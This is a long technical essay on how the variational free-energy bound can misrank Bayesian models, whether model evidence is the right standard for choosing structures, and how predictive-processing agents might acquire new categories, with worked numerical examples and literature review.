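In the coin example, model A (the fair coin) has no hidden quantities and so no gap. Model B (the coin of unknown bias) has the higher log evidence by 0.73 nats, so any q for B with a gap larger than 0.73 ranks A first. The overconfident q, with a gap of 0.66, still ranks B first but lowers B's probability from 0.674 to 0.52. With q left at the prior, B's free energy is 10.00 nats and its probability is 0.044.

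These errors can only make B look worse. If B's free energy were lower than A's, B would certainly have more evidence, because A's free energy is exact. When B's free energy is higher, either model could have more evidence, because a free energy of 10.00 is compatible with any surprise up to 10.00.

An optimiser can fail to find the best q. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (Zhang and Yang, 2023) gives an example with three related parameters. If a program updates all three at once, starting equally far from their best values, each round multiplies the errors by −4/3, so q gets steadily worse. Updating one parameter at a time avoids this. The harder problem is the gap that remains even at the best permitted q, because no permitted q matches the posterior.

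### Weighing a closed box

Suppose someone repeatedly weighs a closed box on a scale whose errors have a variance of 1. Two models describe the contents, and all their priors are Gaussian with mean zero. In the one-part model, the weight of the contents differs from its expected value by one unknown amount with a prior variance of 2. In the two-part model, the box holds two objects whose weights differ from their expected values by independent amounts, each with a prior variance of 1. The sum of these two amounts also has a variance of 2, so both models give every series of readings the same probability, and their Bayes factor is always one.

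Under the two-part model, the readings determine the total weight but not how it divides between the two objects. If one object is heavier than expected, the other must be lighter, so the posterior has a strong negative correlation r between their weights. A factorised q treats the two weights as independent, so it cannot represent this correlation.

The size of the gap follows from the formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians. Choose units in which each object's posterior variance is 1. The best factorised q has the correct means, but it gives each object the variance it would have if the other's weight were known, which is 1 − r². The determinant of its covariance matrix is therefore (1 − r²)², while that of the exact posterior is 1 − r². With the means equal and the variances at their best values, the divergence is half the log of the second determinant divided by the first:

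gap = −½ ln(1 − r²)

The one-part model has a single Gaussian unknown and no gap. If the two models start with equal probability, the two-part model's gap becomes the odds against it.

| Weighings | Correlation between the parts | Gap of the two-part model | Odds against the two-part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.9 | 0.83 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 99 | −0.99 | 1.96 | 7.1 to 1 |
| 999 | −0.999 | 3.11 | 22 to 1 |

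The correct odds are even in every row. A program that compared free energies would assign higher and higher odds to the box holding one object, although no reading could distinguish one object from two. It would also underestimate the uncertainty within the two-part model. After nine weighings, the factorised q gives each object's weight a variance of 0.10, but the correct variance is 0.53.

### Latent states that follow one another

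The box example has two unknowns no matter how many times someone weighs the box. In a time series, each observation adds a new latent state, which can widen the gap between the bound and the log evidence.

This example uses temperatures on pairs of successive days, expressed as departures from the seasonal average. The departures have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, and the thermometer adds errors with a variance of 1. The linked model has the correct correlation, while the unlinked model treats the two days as independent. Both models use a q that factorises over days. The table gives averages per pair, in nats.

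| Model | Surprise | Gap | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 3.42 | 0.42 | 3.84 |
| Unlinked | 3.53 | 0 | 3.53 |

After 100 pairs, the evidence favours the linked model by about 11 nats on average, but free energy favours the unlinked one by 31, and this error grows with more data. The 31-nat margin is nearly twice the 16 nats at which the three-ball agent commits to a rule.

The same thing happens when a program estimates the correlation instead of choosing between two fixed values. The gap is smallest when the correlation is zero, so minimising free energy lowers the estimate. With a very large number of pairs, the estimate settles at about 0.40, whereas exact inference would recover 0.90.

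Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, analysed this kind of bias in simple models. They found that the approximate posterior does not carry uncertainty forward in time, and can look most certain when it is least accurate. They also derived systematic errors in the parameters that variational learning finds. Surprisingly, a fully factorised q sometimes produced less bias than a q that kept some of the links between states. A large gap causes no bias if it is the same for every parameter value, but a smaller gap that varies steeply pulls the estimate towards values where the gap is low.

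More recently, Cheema studied models in which the rule that carries one latent state to the next is also unknown. *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models* proves that q must keep the dependence between that rule and the states to avoid excessive bias in the estimated randomness of the transitions. An agent with this bias would misjudge how predictable its world is.

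### How the bound performs on simulated data

These examples show that the ranking can fail, but not how often it does in models that people use. Beal and Ghahramani (2006), in *Variational Bayesian Learning of Directed Graphical Models with Hidden Variables*, tested the ranking on a problem small enough that they could score every candidate. Their models had two hidden variables with two values each and four observed variables with five values each. The models differed in which hidden variables influenced which observed ones, which left 136 distinct structures. They chose one as the true structure, drew its parameters from the prior, and generated data sets of 10 to 10,240 observations.

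They compared the variational bound with BIC and with annealed importance sampling, their gold standard. The sampling method draws parameters from the prior and moves them towards the posterior in many small steps, here 16,384. At each step it estimates the ratio between successive normalising constants, and the product of these ratios estimates the evidence. The table shows where each method ranked the true structure among the 136.

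| Observations | BIC | Variational bound | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 127 | 115 | 20 |
| 110 | 109 | 113 | 6 |
| 230 | 105 | 54 | 85 |
| 480 | 102 | 44 | 12 |
| 960 | 112 | 13 | 1 |
| 2,560 | 25 | 11 | 1 |
| 5,120 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,240 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A low rank for the true structure isn't necessarily a mistake when there is little data, since the exact evidence may also favour a simpler structure. The bound's disagreement with sampling is better evidence of a mistake. At 960 observations, sampling ranked the true structure first, while the bound ranked it thirteenth and did not rank it first until 5,120 observations. Even so, the bound's probabilities for the 136 structures were far closer to the sampling estimates than BIC's were.

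Scoring every structure on 480 observations took 575 seconds with the bound and 55,000 seconds with one round of sampling. Beal and Ghahramani averaged 26 rounds.

As Beal and Ghahramani point out, the choice of true structure favoured the bound over BIC. The true structure had 50 parameters, and only three of the other structures had more, so a method that penalised complexity too heavily would do badly. They also repeated the comparison between the bound and the methods that need less computation, using 106 new sets of parameters but always the same true structure. The bound usually gave the true structure a better median rank, except over a range of data sizes where an older approximation, the Cheeseman–Stutz score, did better. Some of the variational runs hit their limit of 1,000 iterations before converging, which may have worsened the bound's results.

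The sampling estimates used as the gold standard were also imperfect. True log evidence can't be lower than the variational bound, so a sampling estimate below the bound must be too low. At 10,240 observations, about three quarters of single sampling runs gave estimates below the bound. Some of this is ordinary noise around a tight bound, but the sampler was also rejecting 79% of its proposed moves by then. At small sample sizes, its ranking of the true structure went from 6th at 110 observations to 85th at 230, so individual disagreements between the sampler and the bound in that range deserve little weight.

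Part of the bound gap in this experiment was easy to correct. Swapping the labels of a hidden variable's two values changes nothing observable, so the posterior has mirror-image peaks. A q that covers only one of two well-separated peaks has a gap of at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and each additional hidden variable multiplies the number of peaks. Beal and Ghahramani counted these peaks for each structure and added the missing amount to its score. With 480 observations, this correction moved the true structure from 55th to 44th place.

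### A q that keeps correlations

Penny (2012), in *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy*, judged free energy favourably in brain imaging, where researchers compare models of how brain areas influence one another. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts one nat from accuracy, and BIC subtracts half the log of the number of data points. Free energy subtracts an amount that varies between parameters. If a parameter's standard deviation shrinks to a tenth of its prior value, free energy subtracts up to 2.30 nats, plus an amount that depends on how far the parameter's mean has moved.

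Penny simulated data from pairs of models, where the smaller model was the larger one with some parameters fixed at zero. He based the linear simulations on a brain-imaging experiment with 351 data points per location. The larger linear model had 12 regressors (explanatory variables) and the smaller had 9. BIC therefore penalized the larger model by 8.8 nats for its three extra parameters, and AIC by 3, regardless of how much information the data gave about them. Penny varied the noise and the amount of data, generated data from each model in turn, and did the same with models of interacting brain areas. He concluded that free energy was the best criterion for choosing between models.

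This is good evidence for free energy with a suitable q, but it provides little evidence about a q that factorises over the parameters. Penny's q assumes that the parameters are independent of the noise levels, but it keeps the correlations among the parameters. In the linear models he treated the noise level as known, which makes free energy exactly equal to the negative log evidence. Those simulations therefore compared the exact model evidence with AIC and BIC.

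For the brain models, the method approximates free energy by assuming that the posterior is Gaussian around its peak. Penny notes that the result is no longer a true bound. It can overstate the evidence as well as understate it, so a model can score higher because it is hard to approximate.

Researchers usually read a difference in free energy as a log Bayes factor, and count three nats, or odds of 20 to 1, as strong evidence. Jafarian, Zeidman and colleagues (2019), in *Structure Learning in Coupled Dynamical Systems and Dynamic Causal Modelling*, justify this by saying that the divergence between q and the exact posterior approaches zero as the parameters are fitted. That is true only if the family of distributions allowed for q contains the posterior. With a factorised q, about 800 weighings of the box would produce "strong evidence" for one of two models that make identical predictions.

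Jafarian and colleagues warn that brittle or highly nonlinear systems violate the Gaussian assumption. Modellers normally choose equations and priors that keep the dynamics stable, which also keeps the approximation reasonable. They therefore screen candidate models for ease of fitting before comparing them. A program that invents its own model structures would need to screen them in a similar way.

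### When more data corrects the ranking

David Blei and colleagues wrote in a 2017 survey that selecting a model on the bound was "not justified in theory". Chérief-Abdellatif (2018), in *Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection*, quotes the remark and gives a justification for independent observations. In the theorem, the likelihood is raised to a power α between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of the data. With α at one half, ten coin tosses count as five. The theorem also requires the true model's prior to give enough probability to parameters near the true ones, and the permitted family to contain a q concentrated around them.

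Under these conditions, the data distribution estimated from the selected model approaches the true one about as fast as if the statistician had known the right model from the start. If r is the rate for the true model, the main term of the error bound is r multiplied by (1 + α)/(1 − α). This factor is 3 when α is 0.5 and 19 when α is 0.9, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. The theorem therefore does not cover ordinary Bayesian inference, where α equals 1.

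Chérief-Abdellatif applies the result to choosing the number of principal components, the directions along which data vary most, and extends it to cases where every candidate model is wrong. Earlier, *Consistency of Variational Bayes Inference for Estimation and Model Selection in Mixtures* (Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier, 2018) did the same for the number of components in a mixture, where the usual assumptions behind AIC and BIC fail.

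All these results concern estimating the distribution of the data, which Chérief-Abdellatif distinguishes from identifying the true model. A method that always chose the one-part model of the box would satisfy them, because that model predicts the readings as well as the other model does. The results therefore support relying on the bound for good predictions more than they support the claim that a brain or a program has discovered how many objects there are.

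Zhang and Yang do show when the bound finds the smallest true model. As data accumulate, the posterior of a well-behaved model becomes nearly Gaussian, and the gap of the best factorised q settles at

gap → ½ ln [ det(diag V_c) / det V ]

Here V is the information that one observation carries about the parameters, and V_c is the information it would carry if its latent state were also observed. "Diag" sets the off-diagonal entries to zero. For two parameters and no latent states, the formula reduces to −½ ln(1 − r²), the gap in the box example.

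A constant gap stops affecting the ranking once there are enough observations. A model too simple to capture the truth falls behind by an amount proportional to the number of observations n, and a needlessly large one by about half of ln n for each extra parameter, so the bound eventually chooses the same model as BIC and the exact evidence. But if the better model gains only 0.01 nats per observation, it needs 196 observations to make up a gap of 1.96 nats.

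Zhang and Yang assume that observations are independent given the parameters, and that q can take any form for each observation's latent state. The temperature example breaks the second assumption because its q splits the two linked states within each pair, and the gap between the bound and the log evidence grows in proportion to the amount of data. Longer time series also break the independence assumption. Agents that act in a changing world mostly face data of this kind, so the theorem gives little assurance that the bound will rank their models correctly.

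The box breaks another condition, because Zhang and Yang exclude singular models, in which different parameter values give the data exactly the same distribution. Mixtures with more components than the data need are singular, and so is the two-part model, because any division of the same total fits equally well. The statistician Sumio Watanabe showed that if the data are independent and come from a distribution that the model contains, the surprise exceeds that of the true distribution by roughly λ ln n. In a well-behaved model, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a singular model it can be smaller, because parameters that make no difference to the data are penalized less.

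Shinichi Nakajima, Kazuho Watanabe and others have studied the corresponding coefficient for variational free energy in mixtures, linear neural networks and other models. It can't be smaller than λ, because free energy is an upper bound on the negative log evidence. Where it is larger, the gap between the two grows without limit as n increases. In the two-part model in the box, the penalty in the exact evidence is ½ ln(1 + 2n), so λ is one half, as for a model with a single parameter. With the factorised q, the penalty is ln(1 + n), so the coefficient is one. The free energy penalty therefore counts the second object as a full extra parameter, as BIC would, although the penalty in the exact evidence does not.

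### Reducing the gap

The most direct remedy is to choose q from a richer family. For the box, a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix removes the gap. Zhang and Yang prove that, in the models their theorem covers, keeping the dependence within blocks of parameters never increases the limiting gap. A richer family makes each bound more accurate, but Turner and Sahani found in time series that it doesn't always make learning less biased.

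Sometimes a change of variables is enough. A program can describe the same model of the box by the total of the two unknown amounts and their difference, which are independent in the posterior. A factorised q is then exact, and the odds return to even after any number of weighings.

Another remedy is to estimate the evidence by drawing values of θ from q and averaging p(x, θ)/q(θ). The expected value of this average is the exact evidence, even for a poor q. For the coin with q stuck at the prior, the ratio equals the likelihood, and the average of 100 draws has a standard error of about 12%, which is usually small enough to put model B ahead again. The free energy of the same q is high because it averages the log of the likelihood, so values of the coin's bias that fit the tosses very poorly have a large effect on it.

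This works for the coin because the prior is broad. A factorised q is typically too narrow, so rare draws from its edges receive enormous weights. For two Gaussian unknowns with a correlation of 0.5 or more, the weights from the best factorised q have infinite variance. The bound gap at a correlation of 0.5 is only 0.14 nats, so the simple correction becomes unreliable before the gap is large enough to need correcting. Annealed importance sampling avoids such large jumps but needs the extra computing time that Beal and Ghahramani measured. A practical compromise would be to rank many structures by the bound and sample only for the few at the top, though this would miss a good structure that the bound ranked 113th.

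### Should a limited reasoner penalise models it handles badly?

Defenders of free energy could also deny that the gap is an error. The softmax rule for the best beliefs about models, with the prior and the gap written as separate factors, is

q(m) ∝ p(m) p(x | m) e^(−gap(m))

The last factor lowers the probability of any model whose posterior the reasoner can't represent well. On this argument, a brain with limited means should penalize such models, because a model is useful only through the inferences one can draw from it. A slightly worse model may be a better guide than the true one if the brain can draw more accurate inferences from it.

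The temperature example gives this argument some support. A reasoner restricted to factorised beliefs estimates each day's temperature from a pair of readings. Under the linked model, the reasoner's best estimate uses both days' readings and has a mean squared error of 0.37. Under the unlinked model, the estimate ignores the other day's reading and the error is 0.50. Selecting by free energy therefore rejects the model that gives the better estimates.

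The order changes if the reasoner must also say how sure it is. Under the linked model, it assigns its guesses a variance of 0.16, less than half the true figure. If we score the reasoner by the surprise of the actual temperature under its beliefs, it does worse with the linked model, at 1.17 nats a day against 1.07. The defence therefore holds if the reasoner's success depends on its confidence being right, for example because it must decide whether to take another reading, but not if it only needs a good estimate.

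Even for the first kind of reasoner, the penalty can be the wrong size. Model B with an unlearned bias predicts every toss exactly as the fair coin does, yet its free energy is 3.07 nats higher. In the box example, the penalty grows with more weighings while the predictive loss shrinks. After nine weighings, the factorised two-part model predicts the next reading with a variance of 1.20 instead of the correct 1.11. The average loss is less than 0.002 nats, but the penalty is 0.83 nats. After 99 weighings, the loss is smaller still and the penalty is 1.96 nats.

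The factorised beliefs are badly wrong about each object's weight, but the one-part model that benefits from the penalty doesn't describe the objects separately at all. The penalty therefore seems unfair even for a reasoner who cares about the separate objects.

The gap also does not measure how hard a model is to use. A model that takes a week to fit exactly has no gap, while the two-part model has a large one that disappears when the reasoner switches to the total and the difference. A reasoner who drops the model because of its gap loses the chance to find that switch. Anyone who treats the penalty as a rational response to limited means would first have to show that the reasoner can't find a better q with reasonable effort.

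## Whether model evidence is the right standard for a structure

A reasoner with unlimited computing power could eliminate the gap between the free-energy bound and the evidence, and rank structures by their exact evidence. Statisticians disagree about whether to use that ranking. Defenders regard evidence as the only consistent way to compare hypotheses. Critics reply that it depends too heavily on the prior, that it can favour a model that predicts badly, and that it is a poor guide when every candidate model is false.

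### How evidence penalises needless flexibility

MacKay asks what comes next in the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people say 15 and 19, because the rule seems to be "add 4". But a cubic rule, which replaces each number x by −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, also fits the numbers exactly and continues the sequence with −19.9 and 1043.8.

To compare the rules, MacKay lets the first number and the added number each be any whole number from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101 × 101 combinations produces the sequence, so the evidence for the arithmetic rule is about 1/10,000. The cubic rule needs a first number and three fractions, and very few of the possible fractions work, so its evidence is only 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Even if the two kinds of rule were equally plausible beforehand, "add 4" is therefore about forty million times more probable given the data.

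For a continuous parameter, the evidence is roughly the best-fit likelihood multiplied by an "Occam factor", the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If a parameter could have been anywhere in a range of 100 and the data narrow it down to a range of 1, the factor is 1/100. By contrast, MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) gives an example in which adding more and more bell-shaped curves to a model doesn't lower the evidence, because the extra curves add no new predictions.

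Evidence is also a record of forecasts. By the chain rule of probability,

ln p(x) = ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + ln p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

so a model's log evidence is the sum of its scores for predicting each observation from the ones before it. After h heads in n tosses, model B, the coin of unknown bias, gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the eight heads come first and the two tails last, its forecasts for what actually happened are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9, then 1/10 and 2/11. Their product is 1/495, the evidence calculated earlier, and any other order gives the same product.

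Leave-one-out cross-validation, a common alternative, predicts each toss from all the others. By this measure, model B leads the fair coin by 0.97 nats, compared with 0.73 by the evidence, because cross-validation leaves out B's early forecasts, which were based on little data. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that log evidence is the sum of cross-validation scores over every possible number of held-out observations. They also prove that the log predictive probability is the only forecast score whose total doesn't depend on the order of the data or how they are divided into batches.

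That uniqueness matters in Bayesian epistemology, where a rational person's degrees of belief are probabilities that change by Bayes' rule. If the hypotheses are whole models on a fixed list, the data can change their probabilities only through the evidence. MacKay adds a guarantee that when one of the models is true, its log evidence is higher on average than that of any other fixed model. After ten tosses, the fair-coin model leads by an average of 0.52 nats if the coin is fair, and B leads by an average of 1.08 nats if the bias is drawn from B's uniform prior. A "true model" in this theorem includes a true prior, and MacKay counts models with the same parameters but different priors as different models.

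### A prior that hardly affects inference but decides selection

Someone measures a quantity once and gets y = 2, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. One model says that the true mean is zero. The other draws the mean from a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation t. The Bayes factor in favour of zero is

√(1 + t²) × exp[ −(y²/2) × t²/(1 + t²) ]

and the posterior mean under the second model is y × t²/(1 + t²). The last two columns show the accuracy and complexity of the second model, in nats.

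| t | Bayes factor for zero | Posterior mean | Accuracy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 | −1.67 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.98 | −1.41 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 2.00 | −1.42 | 4.11 |

When t rises from 10 to 100, the posterior mean moves by 0.02 and the fit barely changes, but the Bayes factor rises almost tenfold. Both priors are nearly flat near the observation, but the prior with t = 100 is about a tenth as high there. Bayes' rule divides out this height when computing the posterior, so inference within the model doesn't depend on it. The evidence does depend on it, and the lower height adds 2.27 nats of complexity. The same free energy is used for inference and model comparison, but the height that decides the comparison has almost no effect on the minimisation over q.

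The same formula underlies the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Suppose the average of a set of observations lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, so that a conventional significance test would just reject a mean of zero at the 5% level. Suppose also that the prior for the mean has the same standard deviation as a single observation's error. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, calculates that with 16,818 observations and even prior odds, a Bayesian would be 95% sure that the mean is zero. This is equivalent to having one observation and a prior variance 16,818 times that of the error. As the prior widens without limit, the Bayes factor favours zero whatever the observation was. This is why Robert and MacKay rule out priors of infinite width in such comparisons.

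Robert points out that holding the sample mean at 1.96 standard errors from zero while n grows is artificial. If the true mean differs from zero, that distance increases with n, and the Bayes factor eventually rejects a mean of zero.

Discrete models have the same sensitivity. If model B starts with counts of 1/32 for heads and tails instead of 1, its estimate of the probability of heads after the ten tosses changes from 0.75 to 0.80, but the Bayes factor changes from 2.07 in favour of B to 4.8 in favour of the fair coin. Counts that small put most of the prior probability on coins that nearly always land the same way up, so model B gives a low probability to a sequence with both heads and tails.

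### Is the sensitivity a fault?

Robert thinks model evidence is not the right standard, because someone who has no idea what the mean would be if it weren't zero has no basis for choosing that alternative. The calculation supports him if we take the prior literally. With t = 100, a reading within 2 of zero had a probability of only 1.6%, so a person who expected readings in the hundreds should find it surprising.

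But few people who choose such a prior expect readings in the hundreds. They make it wide so that it won't affect the estimate. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, say that applied priors serve more to stabilise estimates than to record beliefs. If that is what a prior is for, its width gives no reason to prefer one structure over another.

For an account of the brain, the literal reading keeps the single objective but depends heavily on the prior being right. A brain that used t = 100 where t = 10 was correct would choose less well between structures, but it would perceive and learn almost as well, so its errors in perception would not reveal the mistake.

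A hierarchical prior reduces the problem by treating t as unknown. If t is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, the Bayes factor for zero is 1.10. Adding 1,000 and 10,000 raises it only to 1.83, whereas a fixed t of 10,000 would give 1,353. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) gets a similar effect from a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, which keeps the Bayes factor steady as n grows until the favoured mean reaches the edge of the prior's range. An agent that meets many similar quantities can also learn how widely such quantities vary.

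This remedy fits the single objective well, since t becomes one more unknown for q to cover. The candidate values for t still have to be chosen, but errors in that choice matter much less. However, the agent must average over t rather than pick the value with the highest evidence. Picking that value, t = 1.73 here, gives a Bayes factor for zero of 0.45. This method can never find evidence in favour of zero, because the second model includes the first as the case t = 0.

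### When evidence and prediction disagree

People often choose the model with the highest evidence because they expect it to predict best. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argued that this confuses evidence with generalisation, the ability to predict new data. Evidence measures how probable the data were under the prior, while generalisation depends on the posterior.

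One example used 100 noisy points from a curve made by adding nine pairs of sine and cosine waves, with smaller coefficients at higher frequencies. It compared a model with nine pairs of waves to a model with three, and every coefficient in both had a prior standard deviation of 1. The log evidence was 53.8 for three pairs and 28.9 for nine, or odds of about 65 billion to one for the smaller model. Yet with more than 50 points, the larger model predicted new points better. The evidence did not favour the larger model until there were 297 points, because the log evidence still included its poor early predictions.

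The result doesn't contradict MacKay's theorem, because neither model had the right prior. The highest-frequency coefficients had a typical size of 1/81, but the larger model's prior gave them a typical size of around 1. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-pair model a prior that matched how they had generated the data, it predicted well with both few and many points.

MacKay anticipated such failures in 1992. He listed five reasons why evidence and test error might disagree, including that all the models might be poor, and recommended treating a disagreement as a reason to look for better ones. Lotfi and colleagues warn that this advice can lead to overfitting if people keep trying priors until the evidence rises. Both points seem right. A disagreement is good reason to think something is wrong with the models, but someone who has seen the data needs some limit on which priors to try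 next.

They also studied 25 neural networks for classifying images. When the prior on the weights was weak, networks with higher estimated evidence tended to be less accurate on new images, even though the strength of the prior hardly affected accuracy. This result is harder to interpret, because their estimate penalises large networks for their number of parameters in a way that exact evidence would not. The example with the waves is a stronger argument against the standard itself.

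Conditional evidence partly remedies the sensitivity of model evidence to the prior by leaving the first few forecasts out of the sum that gives the log evidence. Fong and Holmes proposed a version in 2019. They simulated 100 points around a straight line and compared a line with a constant. With a prior standard deviation of 1 for the slope, the evidence favoured the line by 2.6 nats. With a standard deviation of 100, it favoured the constant by 2.0 nats. When they used ten of the points for preparatory training, the conditional evidence favoured the line by about three nats under both priors.

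Adding a second reading to the single measurement above shows why this works. If the second reading is also 2, the full Bayes factor for zero is 0.12 when t = 1 and 2.6 when t = 100. If we score only the forecast of the second reading from the first, the factor is 0.23 when t = 1 and 0.19 when t = 100.

Conditional evidence weakens the case for a single objective more than any other reply. Using it amounts to updating only each model's parameters on the first observations, then updating both the parameters and the models' probabilities on the rest. A reasoner who minimised free energy over models and parameters together would update both from the start. Someone must also choose how many observations to leave out of the model comparison, and the free energy does not determine that number. Fong and Holmes acknowledge that their score is no longer fully coherent. Lotfi and colleagues add that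 freely tuning a model to conditional evidence can still cause overfitting.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) answers Lotfi and colleagues with PAC-Bayes theorems, which put a limit on a model's probable error on new data. Because high evidence can tighten that limit, choosing models by evidence has some predictive justification. *Position* (2025) contrasts a bound of this type with other measures of generalisation, many of which change with details of training such as the batch size. The theorems can guarantee a low error when evidence is high, but low evidence doesn't imply a high error, as the normal prior with t = 100 shows.

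*On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood* (2023) proves that masked pre-training, in which a network learns to predict hidden parts of its input, implicitly maximises evidence. This is a notable success for evidence as a training objective. However, the evidence here averages over latent states, while the network's weights remain free to fit the data, as in the M step of expectation maximisation. The result therefore gives little support to the disputed penalty on flexible parameters. The primer calls the debate "far from concluded".

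### Choosing between models that are all false

Bayes' rule gives the models on a list probabilities that add up to one, as though one of them had to be true. If none is true, the rule can still strongly favour one of two equally wrong models, as in a case like one in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). One model gives a coin a 20% chance of heads, the other gives it 80%, and the coin is actually fair. Starting from even odds, each head multiplies the odds for the second model by four and each tail divides them by four, so 52 heads and 48 tails in 100 tosses give odds of 256 to one. About three quarters of such sequences would produce odds at least that high in favour of one model or the other. If either model were true, the probability of getting odds that high against it would be at most 1 in 256.

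Something similar happens with real data. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, reanalysed brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. Dynamic causal models, which describe how brain areas influence one another, gave a probability of 1.00 (to two decimal places) that the sound entered the network through one particular region. They then repeatedly resampled the participants with replacement. Most samples supported that region, but a non-negligible share gave conclusive evidence for another one. In a comparison of nine economic models, one model had a probability of 0.99 on the original data. When they resampled those data, some model exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the samples, and five different models did so at least once.

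In linear regressions, log Bayes factors provably vary more from sample to sample when the models approximate the data in very different ways, have flexibility they don't share, or underestimate the noise. Simplified versions of one parent model share much of their flexibility, so the log Bayes factors should vary less in Bayesian model reduction than in a choice between a few unlike structures. A threshold such as the three-ball agent's 16 nats offers less protection than it seems to, because the odds can pass it by chance if no candidate is right.

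People who don't trust a single winning model are usually advised to average over models. This is consistent with the single objective, since minimising free energy over models gives a distribution over them. But the weights come from the evidence and inherit its faults. For the reading of 2 with even prior odds, the estimate of the mean averaged over both models is 0.83 when t = 10 and 0.14 when t = 100, so the sensitivity to t that affected selection now affects inference too. For the fair coin, an equal mixture of the 20% and 80% models would give the correct probability for every toss, but Bayes' rule soon moves nearly all the weight to one of them.

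### Checking a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi go further and don't rely on model probabilities to choose between models, although they use Bayesian inference within a model. They argue that every model used in the social sciences is false and that enough data would lead researchers to reject any of them. A posterior over false models concentrates on those closest to the distribution of the data, which may not be the ones that answer the scientific question. They also call the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox "a problem without a solution".

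An alternative to using model evidence is to check the fitted model. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates new data sets of the same size, and looks for features of the real data that the simulations rarely reproduce. When Gelman and colleagues studied American voting, they began with a model in which each state had its own level of Republican support but income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that this didn't fit, so they let the effect of income vary by state, without ever calculating the probability that a model was true. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

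If a model fails a check or two models both seem partly right, Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger model that contains the earlier ones as special cases. For the fair coin, this would mean replacing the 20% and 80% models with one that treats the bias as unknown and estimating it from the data, which would give the correct value. Inference in the larger model can still minimise free energy, but they use a different procedure to choose the structure. They accept that model probabilities can be useful for prediction as long as nobody takes them too seriously.

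A defender of evidence can accept the checks and still compare the old and new models by their evidence. MacKay himself describes inference as open-ended, with people developing new models after the data have exposed the faults of the old ones. But free energy may not reveal those faults, which is a difficulty for the single objective. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then tails ten times in a row, the evidence favours the fair coin over model B by 3.7 to one. Every sequence of twenty tosses has the same surprise under the fair coin, 13.86 nats, so the free energy of this sequence is exactly the value expected under that model. Yet only about one in 26,000 such sequences from a fair coin would switch between heads and tails no more than once.

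Anyone who counts the switches can see that both models are wrong. A third model assumes that someone swaps the coin for another at an unknown point. If each coin's bias has a uniform prior and every swapping point is equally likely, this model has about 560 times the evidence of the fair-coin model. We can use model evidence to confirm the improvement only after someone has noticed the pattern and thought of the swap.

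## Where new structures come from

A reasoner who compared only the fair coin with model B could have kept minimising free energy without ever thinking of the swapped coin. Critics of active inference argue more generally that free energy can score a structure but something else has to supply it.

Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues (2022) support this complaint with a proof in *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision*. They are sympathetic to predictive processing and see no reason in principle why it couldn't explain how people acquire concepts. They criticize the simulated agent in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, which Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020) taught to distinguish kinds of animal by filling spare slots.

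### Ducks, geese and ostriches

Smith and colleagues say that an agent's model has "effectively" expanded when the agent assigns an unfamiliar animal to a spare slot, which is a hypothesis it has not used before. Rutar and colleagues reply that the agent has only relabelled a hypothesis from unused to used, since the total number of hypotheses never changes.

A hypothesis is said to represent a category if it is the most probable hypothesis for every instance of that category. An agent can fail in two ways. First, it conflates two categories if one hypothesis represents both. Ducks and geese look alike and live in the same parks, so an agent might treat them as a single kind of bird. Second, it is blind to a category if no hypothesis represents it. Suppose an agent that knows only flamingos, geese and swans encounters ostriches. An ostrich has something in common with all three, so the agent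 takes it for a swan or a flamingo depending on the distance and the light.

The proof assumes that the world contains more categories than the model has hypotheses. The agent is blind to any category that no hypothesis represents. If every category is represented, then by the pigeonhole principle at least two must share a hypothesis, and the agent conflates them. For example, an agent with three hypotheses in a world of ducks, geese, swans and ostriches must either conflate two of the birds or be blind to one.

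Rutar and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that people keep producing new categories. Nobody had a concept of a neutrino before 1930 or of a bitcoin before 2009. Even if evolution had given us the right number of slots for one period, that number would have been wrong for the next.

### What the proof shows beyond finitude

The proof is valid, but it doesn't involve free energy, Bayes' rule or learning. It applies to any system with finitely many distinguishable states, including a human brain. If the world has more categories than a brain has states, people must also conflate some categories or miss some.

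Rutar and colleagues accept that people do both at times, but argue that people don't stay stuck. A child who believes in gucks eventually separates ducks from geese, and an explorer who meets an ostrich makes up a new concept for it, even if the concept is wrong at first. But the proof describes a single moment, so it can't show that an agent with fixed slots stays stuck, which would require filled slots to stay filled. Smith and colleagues use model reduction to reset slots that the agent turns out not to need, which frees them for other animals. Rutar and colleagues leave model reduction out of their analysis because shrinking a model can't increase its total number of hypotheses, but reduction can still change which categories the agent represents.

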